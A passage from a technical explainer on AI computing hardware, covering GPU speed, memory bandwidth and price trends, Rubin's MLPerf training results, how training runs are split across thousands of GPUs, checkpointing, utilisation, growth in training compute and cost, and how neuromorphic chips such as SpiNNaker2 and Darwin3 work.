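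Adjusting for inflation has a smaller effect, raising Epoch AI's figure from 45% to 49%. MIT's prices are unadjusted, so its growth rates for speed per dollar are slightly too low to compare directly with Epoch AI's.

### Memory has fallen behind

Memory bandwidth per dollar has improved slowly. For the fastest GPUs it grew by 5.6% a year, doubling every 13 years. Bandwidth itself grew by 29.6% a year, but higher prices offset most of that gain.

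The move to high-bandwidth memory in 2016 raised bandwidth considerably. The best P100 had more than twice the bandwidth of Nvidia's earlier data-centre cards, although its 16 gigabytes of memory were only half what the largest of those cards had. Across all GPUs with this type of memory, bandwidth grew by 26.8% a year, about twice as fast as on cards with ordinary graphics memory but still much more slowly than arithmetic speed.

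As a result, a program has to do more work with each number it loads. The C870 could do about 4.5 operations for every byte it read from memory, and the B300 can do about 290. Each weight in a layer takes part in one multiplication and one addition per example, so on the C870, where a weight took up 4 bytes, a program had to use each weight for about 9 examples before arithmetic became the limit. On the B300, with 2-byte weights, it needs about 290 examples. Both example counts exclude the time for moving inputs and outputs, so the real requirements are higher.

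Large batches can meet this requirement for matrix multiplication, but not for steps such as rescaling a layer's outputs. Suppose a training run spends 90% of its time on matrix multiplication and 10% on steps limited by memory bandwidth. If both speed up at the rates for the fastest GPUs, after ten years the matrix multiplication will be 187 times as fast and the other steps 13 times as fast. The whole run will be only about 81 times as fast, and the memory-limited steps will take up 61% of its time. In practice, programmers would reorganise the work to avoid some of the memory traffic, but that takes effort and cannot remove all of it.

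Rubin has narrowed the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth for 16-bit training, because its bandwidth is 2.5 times the B300's but its 16-bit speed is only 1.8 times the B300's. In FP4 the gap is unchanged, and both chips have to do about 1,800 operations per byte read from memory to run at full speed.

### Why 64-bit arithmetic became slower

Nvidia's top GPUs have become slower at FP64, the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations often need to limit the build-up of rounding errors over long calculations. Peak FP64 speed reached 67 teraFLOP/s on the H100 in 2022 but is below 2 teraFLOP/s on the B300. AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 at FP64.

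Neural networks do not need 64-bit precision, and a 64-bit multiplier takes up about 16 times as much space as a 16-bit one. Del Sozzo and colleagues think that Nvidia moved transistors from 64-bit circuits to the shorter formats that AI customers use. They therefore count tensor cores and ordinary lanes together, because both take up space on the same chip. Epoch AI's earlier hardware studies fitted separate trends to the two and found that 16-bit speed grew by only 36% a year.

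Rubin partly reverses the decline. Its FP64 speed is 33 teraFLOP/s, about half the H100's peak. The specifications Mujtaba published at Rubin's launch also included 200 teraFLOP/s for 64-bit matrix multiplication, but this figure is not in Nvidia's current list.

### Gains in measured training time

All the trends above use peak speeds, which Nvidia calculates at a clock rate that a GPU can hold only for a limited time. MLPerf Training, a set of tests from the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed level of quality. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each participant repeats the run several times, drops the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest. Most results are still uncertain by roughly 5%.

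Rubin first appeared in the round of November 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared it with the GB300, using the same number of GPUs on both sides:

| Test | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, adjusting a trained model | 72 | 1.5 |
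| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4 |

The median gain is 1.5-fold. Rubin's peak speed is 2.5 times the published peak of the B300, the same generation of chip as the GB300, in FP4 and 1.8 times in 16-bit formats. Six of the seven measured gains are smaller than even the 1.8-fold increase in 16-bit peak speed. Model size does not explain the differences in gain, because DeepSeek-V3 gained the most and the second-largest model, Qwen3.5, was among those that gained the least. The difference between 1.4 and 1.5 means little, given an uncertainty of 5% on each side.

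Nvidia's advertised gain is larger partly because the company compares Rubin with an older chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists Rubin as 3.5 times as fast as the Blackwell GB200 for FP4 training. In the June 2026 round, the GB300 was already up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Even if the best result from each round applied to the same model, Rubin would be 3.2 times as fast as the GB200.

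Rubin's advantage may grow as its software improves. Nvidia reports that new software increased performance by up to 1.6 times between two rounds of the separate MLPerf tests for running trained models. Rubin was up to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300 in those tests, so a headline figure for "AI performance" can be almost twice the best gain in training.

Training speed in the DeepSeek-V3 test also rose roughly in proportion to the number of GPUs. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the training time from 16 minutes to about four. These tests are much shorter than a real training run, so they give little information about failures or other interruptions.

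### From a 1989 workstation to Rubin

The following table extends the comparison back to the machines of the late 1980s. A dash marks a figure that is missing.

| Year | Machine | FLOP/s | Format and type of speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Sun SPARCstation 1 | 7 × 10^5 | Floating point, achieved | – | – | – | – |
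| 1989 | Warp, 10 cells | 8.5 × 10^7 | Floating point, achieved | – | – | – | $350,000 |
| 1998 | Silicon Graphics server, one processor | 1 × 10^7 | Floating point, achieved | – | – | – | – |
| 2005 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 1 × 10^9 | FP32, achieved | – | – | – | $200–500 |
| 2007 | Tesla C870 | 3.5 × 10^11 | FP32, peak | 1.5 GB | 0.077 | 171 W | About $1,500 |
| 2017 | V100 | 1.25 × 10^14 | FP16, peak | 16 GB | 0.9 | – | – |
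| 2022 | H100 | 9.9 × 10^14 | BF16, peak | 80 GB | 3.4 | 700 W | $30,000 |
| 2025 | B300 | 2.25 × 10^15 | FP16, peak | 270 GB | 7.7 | 1,100 W | $55,000 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 4 × 10^15 | BF16, peak | 288 GB | 19.2 | 2,500 W | – |

The speeds up to 2005 are speeds researchers achieved in training, while those from 2007 onwards are theoretical peaks, so part of the jump from the GeForce to the C870 comes from the change of measure. The number format also changes, from 32 bits for the C870 to 16 bits for the V100.

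Rubin's 2,500 watts is each GPU's share of the power for a whole data centre, including its processors and network, so it is not comparable with the other values. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre. MIT estimated the B300's power and price from a board that holds several B300s.

The prices are not adjusted for inflation. Warp's price is for a complete system, the GeForce range is for high-end graphics cards of the time, and the H100's price is what buyers paid in 2023. The C870's price is calculated from the memory per dollar in MIT's data.

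Speeds achieved in training are the fairest basis for a long comparison. Between the SPARCstation and the Silicon Graphics processor, speed doubled every 2.3 years. From that processor to an H100 training Llama 3 in 2024, it rose 40 million-fold in 26 years, doubling about once a year. The later growth was faster partly because of a one-time switch from processors that did roughly one operation at a time to chips that do many thousands at once.

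Speed per dollar also rose, from about 240 FLOP/s for Warp to about 2 million for the GeForce at the top of its price range and about 13 billion for an H100 training Llama 3. This comparison somewhat overstates the GPUs' advantage because it leaves out the price of the computer that each GPU needs to run.

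## How training runs spread across many thousands of chips

The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A single H100 running at 400 teraFLOP/s would take 3,000 years to do that much computation. Split evenly across the 16,384 H100s Meta used, the work would take 67 days. But the GPUs have to exchange data because they use one another's results. The amount of data depends on how the developer divides the work.

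### Copies of the whole model

In data parallelism, every GPU has a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the examples. The programmers of GF11 divided the work this way in 1989. Before each weight update, the GPUs add up their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. With the usual method, each GPU sends and receives up to two numbers per parameter, one to form the sum and one to share the result.

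As a small example, suppose four H100s in different servers train a model with 4 billion parameters. In a 16-bit format, each GPU's gradient takes up 8 gigabytes, and each GPU can send about 50 gigabytes per second to other servers. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring and cuts the gradient into four quarters of 2 gigabytes:

1. In each of three rounds, every GPU sends one quarter to its neighbour, which adds it to its own. Each GPU then holds the complete sum for one quarter.
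2. In three more rounds, the GPUs pass the finished quarters around the ring until each has all four.

Every GPU sends six quarters, or 12 gigabytes, which takes 0.24 seconds. For N GPUs, ignoring the short delay at the start of each round:

time = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × gradient size ÷ bandwidth

For a thousand GPUs the answer is still only 0.32 seconds. However, adding GPUs leaves each one with less arithmetic to do. Suppose each update uses 16.8 million tokens, close to Llama 3's batch size, and each GPU sustains 400 teraFLOP/s:

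| GPUs | Tokens per GPU | Arithmetic (seconds) | Combining gradients (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16,384 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 16,384 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

With 1,024 GPUs, the software can overlap nearly all of the gradient exchange with the backward pass. The backward pass finishes the last layer's gradients first, so the GPUs can send those while they calculate the rest. It takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the exchange moves about 4 bytes per parameter. Whatever the model's size, the exchange therefore fits inside the backward pass if the number of tokens per GPU exceeds the GPU's speed divided by its network bandwidth, which is 400 × 10^12 FLOP per second ÷ 50 × 10^9 bytes per second, or 8,000.

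A larger batch would give each GPU more tokens, but beyond some size, enlarging the batch improves each update only slightly, as GF11's programmers suspected.

Memory is the other limit. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the FP32 master copy and 8 for two running averages the update rule uses. The 4-billion-parameter model needs 64 gigabytes, so it fits on an H100, which has 80. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and needs about 6.5 terabytes, the memory of 81 H100s, before counting intermediate results.

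Sharded data parallelism saves memory by giving each GPU only a slice of these numbers. Each GPU collects a layer's weights from the others just before using them and discards them afterwards, which increases traffic by about half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the resulting overhead at 10 to 15% on 64 GPUs.

### Splitting the model

Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among several GPUs. Each GPU calculates part of every layer, and the GPUs then add their partial results together. In a transformer, they usually do this addition twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The next calculation needs the sum, so the GPUs can do little other work while they wait for it.

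The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 3.2 billion parameters per layer and represents each token with 16,384 numbers. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, eight GPUs need about 16 milliseconds to do one layer's forward arithmetic. They must also add their partial results together twice per layer, which requires each GPU to send 0.94 gigabytes. Inside a server, where an H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second, this takes 2 milliseconds. Between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second, it would take 19 milliseconds, longer than the arithmetic. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of GPUs that share fast links.

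Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs, called a stage, several consecutive layers and sends only the output of each stage to the next. If a stage holds eight of these layers, its arithmetic takes about 130 milliseconds. Sending its output over the slower network takes less than one millisecond if each of the stage's eight GPUs sends an eighth of it.

The drawback is idle time, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first examples reach it, and the first stage runs out of work before the others. Developers reduce this by cutting the batch into pieces, so that several stages can work at once. In the simplest schedule:

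idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (pieces + stages − 1)

With four pipeline stages, splitting each batch into 9 pieces leaves each GPU idle 25% of the time, and splitting it into 17 leaves each idle 15% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the same range of 15 to 25% for four stages. More elaborate schedules reduce idle time but require more messages between GPUs.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. Different GPUs hold different experts, so in each mixture-of-experts layer, every GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the selected experts and then gets the results back. The traffic grows with the number of tokens and the number of experts each token uses. It is also uneven. If many tokens go to the same expert, the other GPUs have to wait for the one that holds it. DeepSeek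 reported that, in training DeepSeek-V3, communication between servers would have taken about as long as the arithmetic, so its engineers wrote a schedule that did both at the same time.

Large runs combine these methods. For the main stage of Llama 3 training, Meta used 16,384 GPUs. It split each copy of the model into 16 pipeline stages, used tensor parallelism across 8 GPUs within each stage, and ran 128 of these 128-GPU copies in parallel.

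### Networks inside and between racks

This arrangement reflects the speed of the links between GPUs. Nvidia's NVLink connects the eight H100s in a server. It also connects the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack, each of which can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Traffic to other racks goes through a network card, typically at 50 to 100 gigabytes per second per GPU. It then passes through a first-level (leaf) switch that serves nearby machines, and often through one or two more levels of switches. A larger group of GPUs with fast links lets developers split a layer, or a set of experts, among more GPUs before they have to use the slower network.

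The higher levels can become congested if many GPUs send data at once. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, choosing machines at random in a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower. It recommends placing the whole job on machines that share a leaf switch or whose switches are one step apart. A run with 100,000 GPUs cannot fit on one switch, so engineers have to plan its traffic around the slower links.

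Some training runs span several clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Data parallelism works best over the slow connections between clusters, because the copies of the model need to exchange gradients only once per update.

### Failures and checkpoints

All the GPUs normally wait for one another at every update, so one slow GPU delays the whole run and one broken GPU can stop it. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and everything else it needs to resume. After a failure, it loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the lost steps.

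Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, while infrequent ones waste more work after a failure. If saving takes s seconds, the software saves every T seconds, and failures happen every M seconds on average, then:

share of time lost ≈ s ÷ T + T ÷ (2 × M)

A training run loses the least time to saving checkpoints and repeating lost work when the interval between checkpoints, T, is the square root of 2 × s × M, where s is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, or about one every three hours. If saving took 30 seconds, the best interval would be about 14 minutes, and the run would lose 7% of its time. With 100,000 GPUs and the same failure rate per GPU, the run would be interrupted every 30 minutes. The best interval would fall to between five and six minutes, and the lost time would rise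 to 18%. If each restart then took ten minutes, restarts would use up another third of the time.

Those results are for a simple system. Operators can lose less time by saving the training state in the background, keeping copies in other machines' memory and holding spare machines ready. Meta kept its effective training time above 90%.

Reflection AI trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs, and the run had to recover from a failure about every five hours. The GPUs also ran slowly for a while after each restart. Reflection AI measured utilisation at 21% of the hardware's theoretical maximum in steady operation, and these slow periods lowered the average to 18%. After accounting for the time lost to interruptions, useful work was about 14% of the maximum.

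### Measured utilisation

Even a single GPU cannot reach its advertised peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of language models trained without dangerous biological information, cites 794.5 teraFLOP/s as the most an H100 achieves in matrix multiplication, or 80% of the advertised peak. Its own training runs on 128 H100s averaged 558 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 56% of that peak.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports a much lower utilisation, 26%, for an 8-billion-parameter image and video generation model trained on 256 GB200 GPUs. The training software recomputed intermediate results to save memory, and counting this repeated work raises the figure to 33%, close to the 34% that the GPUs' own counters showed.

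| Run | GPUs | Utilisation | TeraFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models, 2025 | 128 H100 | 56% | 558 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | 380–430 |
| Image and video model, 2026 | 256 GB200 | 26% | about 650 |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% in steady operation | about 470 |

The H100 runs fit the expectation that utilisation falls as clusters grow. In Meta's run, it fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384 because the batch stayed the same size, so each GPU had fewer tokens to process. It fell to 38% when Meta trained on very long passages, which Meta also had to divide among GPUs.

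The 256-GPU run used a different model and different chips from Llama 3, which may explain its lower utilisation; the number of GPUs does not. A GB200 has 2.5 times the 16-bit peak of an H100, but a program that spends much of its time waiting for memory or the network cannot use all of the increase. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to aim for more than 40% utilisation and to look for faults below 30%. Both 2026 runs fall short of that target, but each of their GPUs did more arithmetic per second than one of Meta's H100s.

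Epoch AI found utilisation estimates for 22 leading models since 2018. Among these, utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. The sample is small, but better software seems to have at least offset any efficiency lost as clusters grew.

### Growth of the largest runs

The largest published estimate of training compute for a single model is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). That is 2 billion times Epoch AI's figure for AlexNet, or average growth of about 4.6-fold a year over 14 years.

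| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 12-fold |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.2-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.5-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.9-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.7-fold |

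AlphaGo Lee was the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and the four later models are general language models. AlexNet did not hold the record for training compute in 2012, because Google's network on 16,000 CPU cores used slightly more, 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

The record for training compute grew about 3,000-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, or 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models, which uses the five largest models at any time, has grown faster since 2020, at about fivefold a year (90% interval of four- to sixfold) and about 10,000-fold in total. Starting from GPT-3 makes the record's growth look slower, because GPT-3 used nearly three times as much compute as the next largest model in the database at the time.

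The slow growth since Grok 4 is harder to interpret. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate of training compute, so a larger run may be missing. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, estimates marked "likely" may be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, and "speculative" ones by a factor of 31. GPT-6 Astra's estimated lead over Grok 4 is less than a factor of two, which is smaller than either margin of error.

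OpenAI's disclosures about the hardware are at least consistent with the estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive identified them as Grace Blackwell chips. At 2,500 teraFLOP/s each and an assumed utilisation of 30%, 100,000 of them would take 145 days to perform 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. They could have done it faster with FP8 arithmetic.

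### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the three quantities whose product is training compute, using models since 2018. The last column shows what each quantity would contribute if its median rate continued for eight years.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth | Factor over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% | 16 |
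| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 41% | 67 |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% | 30 |

Because the rates multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its rate divided by the logarithm of the product of all the rates. For faster chips, this is ln(1.41) ÷ ln(1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53) = 0.34 ÷ 1.29, or 27%.

Together the three factors give a 31,000-fold increase in compute over eight years. With the same number of chips and the same training time, compute would have grown only 16-fold. The three rates multiply to 3.65-fold growth a year, lower than the 4.17-fold growth Epoch AI measured directly, because one or more of the figures are missing for many models.

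A comparison of AlexNet with GPT-6 Astra gives the single chip a larger role, since it includes the arrival of tensor cores in 2017. It uses the assumed utilisation above:

| | AlexNet | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Achieved speed per GPU (FLOP/s) | 4.3 × 10^11 | 7.5 × 10^14 | 1,700 |
| Training time (days) | 5.5 | 145 | 26 |

On a log scale, half of this growth came from using more GPUs and about a third from faster ones. If OpenAI had used only two Blackwell GPUs, the same number of GPUs as AlexNet, it would have needed about 20,000 years to finish its training run.

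Most of the growth in the number of chips per training run is recent. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares a Google network trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Llama 3.1, trained on 16,384 in 2024. Cluster size grew about 1.5-fold a year over that period, then about sixfold in the two years to GPT-6 Astra.

Longer runs cannot contribute indefinitely. A developer who wants to release a model on a given date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones and less time. If progress multiplies the value of each day's computing by g every year, and the run cannot benefit from progress after it starts, the best length is:

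length in years = 1 ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that the computation chips deliver per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and that better algorithms multiply this by 3, for a combined gain of about fourfold a year. At that rate, the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6 to 14 months because the estimate for algorithms is so uncertain. Training runs for leading language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027 if that continued. Training compute, which has been growing about fivefold a year, would then grow about 3.6-fold a year if the other trends behind it continued. Developers could make up the difference only by adding chips faster or improving them faster.

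### The cost of a run

Using more chips for longer can raise the total cost of training even when each operation gets cheaper. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's 2026 dashboard gives 3.5-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, compute per dollar grows about 1.4-fold, close to the improvement in chip price-performance.

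Cottier and colleagues' trend is for amortised cost, which counts only the share of the hardware's working life that a run uses. At an estimated $55,000 each, 100,000 B300 GPUs would cost $5.5 billion. If they lasted four years, a 145-day run would use about a tenth of that life, or about $550 million. Electricity, networking and staff would add to the bill. A developer therefore needs access to equipment worth billions of dollars for a run that costs much less, and afterwards uses it for other work or rents it out.

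### Capacity for training, experiments and users

Epoch AI measures installed capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (*Largest AI Data Center*). A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and a Rubin GPU as almost 9, although Rubin is only four times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit formats. At the GB200 rate, the 100,000 GPUs behind GPT-6 Astra amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

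The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at about sixfold. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by July 2026. Rubin brought in $20 billion the following quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Google's TPUs are also a large part of the supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity was 2 million H100-equivalents, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

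These are additions to the stock, which is much larger:

| Capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold through 2025 | 20.2 million |
| Used by five leading developers, December 2025 | 6.1 million |
| Used by OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Largest known data centre, November 2026 | 1.5 million |
| GPUs for GPT-6 Astra's training run | about 250,000 |

The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Larger sites could exist, since the sites Epoch AI tracks held only about a quarter of global capacity in March 2026, but it searched for the biggest ones first. The record for a single site was the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since then. Colossus 2 could repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in about 24 days if the whole site could work on one model at 30% utilisation and its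 16-bit speed matched that of 1.5 million H100s.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) together use about 30% of the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025. The uncertainty is large, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use.

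In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users and the other half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research computing went into experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. If that was also true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total computing.

Developers run these experiments because a failed large run is expensive. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic says that a laboratory wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long run. Spending on experiments can therefore rise while the largest run shrinks. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI put the company's research computing budget at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

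## How neuromorphic chips work and how many cores they have

In 1990 Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, argued in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* that brains process information with far less energy than digital computers because they compute directly with physical processes. A digital chip needs many transistors to add two numbers, and it switches each of them fully on or off. In the circuits Mead proposed, the current through a single transistor could represent a quantity. These circuits calculated with the tiny current that a transistor passes even below its threshold voltage. This current grows exponentially with the voltage, much like the flow of ions through a nerve cell's membrane. In digital chips this leakage wastes power, and it later helped to end the rise in clock speeds.

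No two transistors are exactly alike, so analogue currents are imprecise. Mead expected the circuits to correct for this by adapting, as nervous systems do. Most of the large neuromorphic machines built since then are digital, which avoids the problem. They resemble the brain in how they are organised. Neurons exchange brief spikes, each processing unit has its own memory, and a unit works mainly when signals reach it.

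### One time step of a spiking neuron

The most common model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is a voltage v, which rises when an input current I arrives and otherwise leaks back towards a resting value E. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Darwin3*, describe a Chinese neuromorphic chip and give an equation for such neurons. Without an optional term that makes a neuron less sensitive after each spike, it is:

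τ × dv/dt = −(v − E) + I ÷ g

Here τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away, and g is the conductance of the connection. A digital chip cannot follow this curve continuously, so it moves forward in steps, often of one millisecond. With a resting value of zero and the constants folded into the weights, each step is:

new v = a × old v + the weights of all connections on which a spike arrived

If the new v is above a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets v to zero. The factor a is 1 minus the step length divided by τ, so it is 0.9 for a τ of 10 milliseconds. Suppose v is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and spikes arrive on connections with weights 0.3 and 0.1. The new voltage is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.12, so the neuron fires. If only the second spike had arrived, the voltage would have been 0.82, and the neuron would not have fired.

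A spike is either present or absent, so the neuron adds the connection's weight without multiplying it. In an ordinary network layer, every connection takes a multiplication and an addition for each example, even if the input is zero. In a spiking network, a connection takes one addition, and only when a spike arrives. The leak still takes one multiplication per neuron in every step.

How much work this saves depends on how many steps the network needs. An ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiply-adds. If a tenth of the inputs spike in each step, the spiking version takes 100,000 additions per step. After ten steps it has done a million additions, and most of the saving is lost.

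### How a spike travels between cores

Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, describe how a spike travels through the successor to Manchester's SpiNNaker, which engineers in Dresden and Manchester developed together:

1. A timer wakes all the cores at the start of each step. Each core reads a queue of the spikes that reached it during the previous step.
2. For each spike, the core uses a 32-bit identifier to look up which of its neurons the sender connects to, and adds the weights to their inputs.
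3. The core updates its neurons. If one fires, the core sends out a 40-bit packet with that neuron's identifier.
4. The chip's router looks up the identifier in a table and forwards the packet to the right cores and neighbouring chips, whose routers do the same.
5. The receiving cores' hardware puts the identifier in their queues without interrupting their processors. A core that has finished its work sleeps until the next timer signal.

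The packet contains no destination or weight. If a neuron connects to 1,000 others on ten cores, the routers copy the packet only where the paths divide, and each core looks up its own 100 or so weights. In Darwin3, the sending core instead looks up the destination core's address and writes it into the packet, and the receiving core has a second table with the neurons and weights.

A core that receives too many spikes to process in a millisecond starts the next step late. It can catch up, but until then it may count some spikes in the wrong step, so a simulation under heavy load is not exactly reproducible.

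Storing the weights beside the cores avoids reading them from off-chip memory, which by Dally's figures uses more than 100 times as much energy as reading from a small memory nearby. But local memory is small. A SpiNNaker2 core has 128 kilobytes for its program, its neurons and their weights. With 16-bit weights, that is enough for at most 65,000 separate connections. If the core simulates 1,000 neurons, each can have about 65 connections, while a neuron in the human cortex has thousands. The chip can also use up to 8 gigabytes of external memory, but in mid-2026 its software for spiking networks did not yet support this.

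Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems at Manchester, says in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that keeping memory close to the computation saves energy but restricts which algorithms the hardware can run.

### Where the energy saving comes from

A single operation on a neuromorphic chip can use more energy than one on a GPU. Ma and colleagues list the energy to process one spike on one connection as 5.5 picojoules for Darwin3, 26 for IBM's TrueNorth and 11,300 for the first SpiNNaker. Intel's first Loihi chip needs 23.6, according to simulations run before it was made. Dally's figures imply roughly 2 picojoules for each multiply-add in a GPU's matrix instruction. At those rates, Darwin3 has to skip more than half of a network's operations to use less energy than the GPU, and Loihi and TrueNorth have to skip more than 90%. The comparison is rough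 because the GPU figure leaves out the energy for bringing data from memory.

The saving therefore has to come from doing less work and using little power when idle. A SpiNNaker2 chip uses 0.24 watts with all its cores asleep. Scholze and colleagues also had each core run at one of two speeds in each millisecond, depending on how many spikes had arrived. In a gesture-recognition test, this used 28% less energy than running all the cores at the higher speed.

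One test compared the SpiNNaker2 chip with Nvidia's A100 on six layers from ordinary neural networks, using 8-bit arithmetic. The A100 drew over 100 watts even for the smallest layer, which had 512 inputs and 64 outputs. It finished nine times as fast as SpiNNaker2 but used 21 times as much energy. Part of the energy gap arose because the A100's software had to process at least 17 examples at once, while SpiNNaker2's minimum was four. If all of those examples had been useful, the A100 would have used only about five times as much energy per example.

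On the largest matrix multiplication, SpiNNaker2 took 720 times as long as the A100 GPU and used four times as much energy, mostly because it had to keep fetching data from external memory. SpiNNaker2 used less energy than the A100 on four of the six layers but more on the two matrix multiplications, where the GPU could reuse each weight hundreds of times.

Networks designed for this kind of hardware do better. In one small language model, a unit sends a signal only when its value passes a threshold. SpiNNaker2 used 65 millijoules per input to run it, compared with 1,190 for the A100, but took eight times as long. Both chips processed one input at a time, which suits a sensor or a robot. GPU training normally uses large batches, where the A100's high standby power matters much less.

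### Processors, digital circuits and analogue circuits

Engineers have built neurons in three main ways, which differ in how much a user can change after the chip is made. The figures below are from Ma and colleagues and Scholze and colleagues.

| Chip | What calculates the neuron | Cores per chip | Neurons per chip | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | Software on small processors | 18 | 16,000 | Set by software |
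| SpiNNaker2 | Software on small processors, with accelerators | 152 | 150,000 | Set by software |
| TrueNorth | Fixed digital circuit | 4,096 | 1.05 million | 1 bit |
| Loihi 2 | Programmable digital circuit | 128 | 1.05 million | 1 to 9 bits |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Analogue circuit | 4 | 512 | 6 bits |

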